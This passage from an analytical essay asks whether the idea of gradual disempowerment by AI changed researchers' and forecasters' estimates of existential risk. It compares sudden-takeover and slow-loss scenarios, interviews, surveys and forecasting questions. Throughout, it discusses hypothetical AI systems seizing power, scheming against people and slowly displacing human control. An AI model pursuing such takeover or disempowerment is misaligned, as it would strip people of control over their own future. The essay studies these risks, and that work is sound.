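A forecaster can imagine 100 futures and assign each one to just one of the five entries. Counting each future only once keeps her from confusing "additional" with "conditional." She can then count how many futures under each entry end in extinction and how many leave people alive, and report whichever total someone asks for.

This rule settles most of the overlaps. If AI systems seize power and their factories then slowly make the Earth unlivable, the case counts as sudden takeover, because people lost control before the factories spread. Critch used a similar rule when he included such cases in his 35%. The production web counts as gradual disempowerment if people lose the ability to stop it before any machine uses force against them, whether a forecaster blames competition or misalignment. It counts as sudden takeover if its drones threaten heads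 of state while governments could still shut it down.

A slow decline followed by a seizure of power is hard to classify. Suppose that by 2040 AI systems run most of the economy, the police and the news, and that in 2045 some of them seize control. The takeover was the first irreversible event if people could still have taken back their influence in 2044; otherwise, the gradual loss before it was. People in that future may never find out which is true, because nobody tried to take the influence back before the takeover. Christiano said that people could still have changed the outcome during Part I of his story, so his version belongs under sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues thought people might pass the point of no return well before any takeover, which would put the same events under gradual disempowerment. A forecaster who can't decide can split the probability of these futures evenly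 between the two entries, and her total will be the same however she divides it.

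## 2025 and 2026: who adopted the idea and what happened to their estimates

By late 2026, gradual disempowerment had its own research workshop, critics, and a place beside takeover in scholarly accounts of AI risk. It is harder to tell whether the idea made anyone think AI was more dangerous, because a risk estimate from 2025 or 2026 shows a change only when compared with an earlier estimate from the same person. Some of the idea's best-known supporters had also held a version of it for years, so their earlier estimates may already have reflected it.

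### Where people put the slow path

The phrase predates the paper. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a May 2024 summary of interviews with researchers, listed "gradual human disempowerment" among the threats that some of them emphasized. Interest in the idea also appears in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey report published a month after the paper. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. One respondent objected to the idea that the risk "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society." The respondent's examples were fake news, inequality caused by automation, and autonomous weapons that make military clashes more likely. These are closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms than to a permanent loss of influence.

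A July 2025 conference published the shorter paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Its reviewers evidently thought the argument worth discussing, but accepting a position paper doesn't commit anyone to an estimate of the risk. The same week, Duvenaud and others held a workshop on what a stable civilization might look like after AGI. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute supported the workshop and recounts it in *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

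Scholars outside computer science also discussed the idea. Jedlička treats the gradual scenarios as a new kind of existential risk account, distinct from the conventional ones about rapid takeover. He cites Krook (2025), who refers directly to the gradual hypothesis and expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy, up to a tipping point where people lose control of society.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, also separates two routes, one through a catastrophe and one in which people gradually lose their ability to act, with no acute disaster. The routes can affect each other, since dependence on AI can leave institutions less able to withstand a catastrophe, and a catastrophe can speed up disempowerment. Humanity is safe only if it avoids the endpoints of both. For example, if it had a 90% chance of avoiding the first and, having avoided the first, a 95%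 chance of avoiding the second, its chance of avoiding both would be 85.5%. The paper gives formulas for combining such probabilities but no values for them.

Duvenaud and Krueger, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, differ on how gradual disempowerment relates to a faster loss of control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems, Duvenaud said he thought gradual disempowerment would most likely come first and a faster loss of control would follow. The host, Rob Wiblin, said he was unsure what he thought of the idea and compared it to a beta version of a product. Krueger talks about social and technical causes of the same bad outcomes, so he sees the slow path partly as an explanation of how people might end up facing a hostile AI.

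### Attention and probability

A new workshop or research program on gradual disempowerment does not necessarily mean that people now consider it likely, because a researcher may choose a problem that few others are working on. Suppose she gives takeover a 20% chance, with 1,000 people trying to prevent it, and gradual disempowerment a 5% chance, with only 10. That is 0.02 percentage points of risk for each person working on takeover and 0.5 for each person working on gradual disempowerment. She could reasonably switch to gradual disempowerment while still thinking takeover four times as likely.

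Duvenaud considers work on sudden loss of control underfunded, but he told 80,000 Hours that the question of how to align a whole civilization gets even less funding relative to its importance. In one sense, though, he didn't consider the question neglected at all, because nobody opposes better institutions.

In a February 2026 survey, the organizers of an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk work asked attendees which risks deserved more effort, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers favored, on average, more work on people using AI to seize power (+0.78) and slightly less on takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14). A reader could easily mistake this preference about resources for a shift in probability away from AI takeover.

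But the organizers had asked about extra effort, and the case for that depends on how much each problem already gets. One critic pointed out that anyone who assumed a fixed budget had to mark some risks down to mark others up. The critic also said that widely read memos at the meeting had promoted human takeover as a priority, though an organizer thought many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward less. Even a real shift in priority toward human takeover would be weak evidence about gradual disempowerment, which is a different outcome.

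### Duvenaud's estimates

As with the 2020 survey, showing that the idea changed someone's estimate of total risk requires their estimates from before and after they accepted it. Both estimates have to cover the same outcome and period, and nothing else, such as faster AI progress, should explain the difference.

Shapira (2025) attributed an 85% estimate to Duvenaud in the April 2025 episode *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*. The episode's title and description don't specify an outcome or a deadline. Four months later, Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that his estimate was 70% to 80%. He may have become a little less pessimistic or had a different outcome in mind. Both figures date from after the paper, so they can't show how it affected his overall estimate.

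Wiblin had asked Duvenaud to divide his estimate between acute and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only the total. He defined doom as a world in 2100 where almost everything he values has been destroyed. People in that world might not literally be dead, but might survive as poor-quality digital copies that nobody ever runs. Wiblin's written summary gives the same percentage for the destruction of "much of what humanity values," which sounds like a less severe outcome.

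The division is difficult because he expects some gradual disempowerment first, perhaps until much of the military is automated and people have little connection to the state, and then probably something faster, such as a coup or an alignment failure. To use invented numbers, if his total were 75%, with 10 points from takeover alone, 15 from gradual disempowerment alone and 50 from one followed by the other, his figure for gradual disempowerment could be anything from 15% to 65%, depending on how he counted the mixed cases.

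Duvenaud's total estimate of 70% to 80% depends heavily on his values. Wiblin asked how far it would fall if Duvenaud thought a future full of competing intelligent beings was good, even if they had replaced humanity. He said it would fall to only 5% or 10%, mostly because a stable ruling power might lock in the wrong values. About nine-tenths of his estimate therefore comes from futures that someone with other values might welcome.

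Duvenaud gives such a high figure mainly because no one has ever escaped competition. He thinks every animal has had to evolve into something it would find alien or die out, and that humans are now in the same position. But animals could not see what was coming or make agreements to prevent it. Duvenaud called honest AI advice the biggest reason for hope. He said that AI would strengthen both the pressures against people and their ability to coordinate, and that it was "not at all clear" which would prove stronger in the long run. That remark would fit a figure near 50% better than one near 80%, though his total may also cover other dangers.

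An earlier interview suggests that David Duvenaud knew the idea before the 2025 paper. In February 2022, Gates asked him to picture the world fifty or more years ahead (*Interview with David Duvenaud*, 2022). He predicted that most people would be economically marginalized even before AI was generally stronger than humans, because companies would have a huge incentive to remove unreliable people from their operations. He thought people who stopped being useful would inevitably lose their power, and compared them to monkeys, whose future now depends on what humans decide.

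He had already read Christiano and Critch. He thought their stories had the same middle, in which people realize that opaque systems are making most of the decisions but depend on them too much to turn them off. He told Gates that whatever took over would probably have a great time, while people today would struggle to preserve their values. A similar distinction lowered his 2025 estimate from 70% or more to 10% or less.

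Duvenaud didn't give Gates a probability of catastrophe. When she asked how good his fifty-year future was, he called it "pretty optimistic," since so many of today's jobs are terrible. He was rating one imagined future, not estimating the chance of the worst ones, so his answer is compatible with a 70% to 80% chance of doom. So for Duvenaud, the paper gave a new name to something he already expected. His total estimate before he came to expect it is unknown.

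### Krueger's estimate

David Krueger gave a rough figure in interviews from April and June 2026. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that on the current trajectory the end of humanity was "more likely than not." He also described very bad outcomes in which people survive on the edge of society. They might be confined to Earth while AI explores the universe, or live as pets or farm animals do now.

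If Krueger's figure covers only extinction, as the interview suggests, it leaves out every form of gradual disempowerment that people survive, and his chance of any permanent loss of control would be even higher. His estimate is also for what happens "on the current trajectory", so it assumes that nobody ends the race to superintelligence. Krueger founded an organization, Evitable, to end that race.

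Krueger doesn't divide the figure between slow and sudden paths, and his account of the causes suggests why he might find that hard. Many safety researchers worry that a technical mistake by designers will produce a system that ruthlessly pursues the wrong goal. Krueger thinks that could happen, but he also thinks a company might build such a system on purpose, because one that pursues profit above all else would be competitive. He calls this competitive pressure "adopt or die." People who let AI make their decisions end up with more money but no longer decide how to spend it.

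Krueger, too, had this worry long before 2025. He told Mattila that before he heard about deep learning in 2012, he thought AI was centuries away and was more concerned with how society could solve collective action problems. Deep learning then convinced him that superintelligence might arrive within his lifetime. If his estimate rose after 2012, that shorter timeline is an obvious explanation, and it doesn't involve discovering a new path. In 2026 he expected superhuman AI within about four years, which could have raised his estimate again.

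### Estimates that changed for other reasons

The closest thing to a proper before-and-after comparison comes from Robins, a forecaster outside the group that wrote the paper. In June 2025 he explained his estimate in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). About a year later he gave 17.42%, more than six times as high. Gradual disempowerment became much better known during that year, but the two numbers alone don't show that it caused the increase.

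Robins explained his increase differently. He had worked through a list of eleven claims, and in the first version he scaled down the result to allow for considerations outside his argument. He later decided that this scaling method was completely wrong and had reduced his estimate more than tenfold. His own argument now gave 42.22%, which he lowered to 17.42% after taking everything into account. He attributed most of the increase to the new method and a modest part to new evidence, and wrote that the past year had strengthened his belief in rapid AI progress. The claims he reassessed were already on his list, so he seems neither to have added a path nor to have shifted risk between paths.

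By contrast, David Dalrymple, who ran a British research program on using mathematical proofs to make AI safe, had lowered his P(doom) to 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. In the same conversation, he discusses his turn toward moral realism (the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them) and the prospect of coalitions of aligned AI systems, both of which could make a person more hopeful.

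A researcher's total risk estimate can fall even when she adds gradual disempowerment to it. Suppose she once put 20% on AI takeover and had never considered gradual disempowerment. Good news about alignment lowers her takeover estimate to 3%, and she then gives gradual disempowerment 2%, all of it taken from futures she had thought safe. Her total has fallen from 20% to 5%, but it would have fallen to 3% without the addition.

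A person's risk estimate can also change because of politics, even if her threat model stays the same. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025) put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under the most ambitious safety plan and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Someone who accepted both figures and thought those two cases equally likely would estimate the overall risk at 41%. If she came to think the no-effort case three times as likely as the ambitious plan, her estimate would rise to 58%. Greenblatt was estimating only takeover, so these figures don't include gradual disempowerment.

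### People who did separate the two paths

A few people in online discussions have distinguished slow from sudden loss of control more clearly than the paper's co-authors have. One LessWrong commenter put about 40% on something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy. They put 20% on AI systems secretly scheming against people, and lowered the chance of a direct takeover to 10% after allowing for safety measures. If the 40% and 10% outcomes don't overlap, they total about 50%.

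This commenter clearly considers slow failure more likely than takeover. But the 40% includes dictatorship by humans, so gradual disempowerment may be a small part of it. The commenter attributed the drop from 20% to 10% to the safety measures rather than to a shift of probability toward the slow path, and gave no earlier total.

Another commenter did not expect people to lose power to AI unless there was a misaligned takeover or people chose AI systems as their successors. This commenter thought other cases were possible but too improbable to affect how one should talk about the risk, which amounts to rejecting gradual disempowerment as a substantial addition to it. A participant in the same exchange expected permanent disempowerment by AI systems that were "weakly" aligned, roughly as well as people are aligned with one another. That outcome could be classed as misaligned takeover or gradual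 disempowerment, depending on how much alignment the categories require and whether the systems seize power.

The most suggestive sign of a shift comes from an EA Forum commenter who thought alignment research would probably progress enough to avoid extinction, partly because AI capabilities seemed less likely to jump suddenly. The commenter now saw gradual disempowerment as very important, neglected and extremely hard to prevent. Their concern seems to have moved toward the slow path, but they gave no numbers. Progress in alignment and a less sudden takeoff would have lowered their estimate of takeover even if they had never heard of the slow path, so it is hard to tell whether the idea itself changed that estimate. The same difficulty applies to the 69% of researchers in the 2020 survey who had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario.

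The term "gradual disempowerment" has at least made it easier to say what an estimate leaves out. A speaker at one talk, for instance, specified a violent, recognizable robot rebellion and excluded gradual disempowerment. An estimate for that scenario would be easy to compare with another person's estimate for takeover.

### Surveys and forecasting questions

The February 2026 meeting's organizers also ran a survey on the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100." The median answer was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question is broad enough to include gradual disempowerment, but the survey didn't measure it separately, so the answers can't show how much of the risk respondents attributed to it.

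Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10%, saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and noted that such a future might not be bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived, and excluded one where people deliberately handed control to successors who kept those values. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives even today. Respondents who expected the same future could therefore have given very different answers.

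In the online discussion of these results, another commenter put the probability of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. That is higher than the survey's median for extinction or disempowerment by any route before 2100, although it covers a narrower outcome and a much shorter period. Differences between people's estimates can easily be larger than any change the slow path would make to one person's total.

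*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organizers of the Harvard event added the word "unimpeded" to a question they adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If an audience member took this to mean that nobody would restrict AI, her answer was conditional on that assumption. She might have answered 50% but thought restrictions were as likely as not and would cut the risk to 10%. Her unconditional estimate would then be 30%. The word matters especially for the slow path, because much of the disagreement about that path is over whether people would step in.

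Forecasting sites keep dated histories of predictions, so they could show estimates changing over time. By January 2025, 16 people had answered the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* Their combined forecast was 7.9%, with a range of 3% to 23%. Sixteen people are too few to generalize from, and the 2030 deadline excludes most slow versions of the scenario. The question also covers only administration, while Kulveit and colleagues' fears included the economy and culture.

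Deger Turan, one of the paper's six authors, runs Metaculus. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Turan and others were trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI in 2030 and threats to American democracy. All three could give a forecaster useful hints, but a high adoption score wouldn't measure disempowerment, because a country could adopt AI quickly and still leave people able to reverse course.

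Duvenaud said such an index is hard to build because its questions would have to define what it means for a group to want something, then compare what happens with what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. Asking about an event can also suggest that it is likely. As an example, he imagined a visitor from the future asking whether he was worried about Lithuania invading Canada, and said he would not have been worried until he was asked.

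He and several colleagues, including Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models, are working on a way around this. They are training language models only on old text, such as everything written up to 1930. They can then check how much probability a model assigns to real headlines from 1940, improve the method, and use it with a current model to forecast the 2030s. The model has to spread its probability over every headline it might write, so no single question can influence its forecast. One practical obstacle is that misdated later writing keeps getting into the old text.

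If this works, it could show which kinds of social change are predictable at all. It would help less with predicting the final step to permanent disempowerment, because the headlines since 1930 include no such event to test a forecast against.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | Estimate | Treatment of the slow path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud | 85% in April 2025, 70–80% in August 2025 | Likely to come before a faster loss of control | Idea relabelled; effect on total unclear |
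| Krueger | Above 50% in 2026, for the end of humanity | Shares social causes with other paths | Idea relabelled; effect on total unclear |
| Robins | 2.76% in June 2025, 17.42% about a year later | Not among his main stated reasons | Unclear; he mainly changed his method |
| Dalrymple | Lowered to 5% | Not separated | Unclear |
| Greenblatt | 7–75% in October 2025, for takeover | Outside the estimate | Unclear |
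| LessWrong commenter | About 40% slow or concentrated power, 10% takeover | Separate, and more likely than takeover | Unclear; no earlier total |
| LessWrong commenter who doubted the slow path | None | Possible but improbable | Rejected |
| EA Forum commenter | None | The more pressing remaining danger | Possibly shifted |
| Jedlička | None | Unlikely to happen as described | Rejected |

None of the nine cases meets the standard for showing that the idea changed someone's total risk estimate. Robins comes closest, because he gave two dated estimates, but he gave other reasons for the change. Other people have also published views on AI risk, so a clear case may exist outside these nine. Two of the nine are among the six people who wrote the paper, and for both there is much better evidence that they had long held the idea than there is about how it affected their estimates.

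Nobody in the table clearly added the risk of gradual disempowerment to an earlier estimate of total risk. Critch's 85% from 2024 is still the clearest example of adding two separate risks together, but it also has no earlier total to compare it with.

### Numbers without their categories

Most people first encountered these estimates after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and posted about it online. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. The figures they saw were often 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher.

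Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautioned that people mean different outcomes by "doom." If a reader has adopted a researcher's estimate and later finds the argument for gradual disempowerment convincing, she has to find out which outcomes the researcher counted before she can tell whether to raise the estimate.
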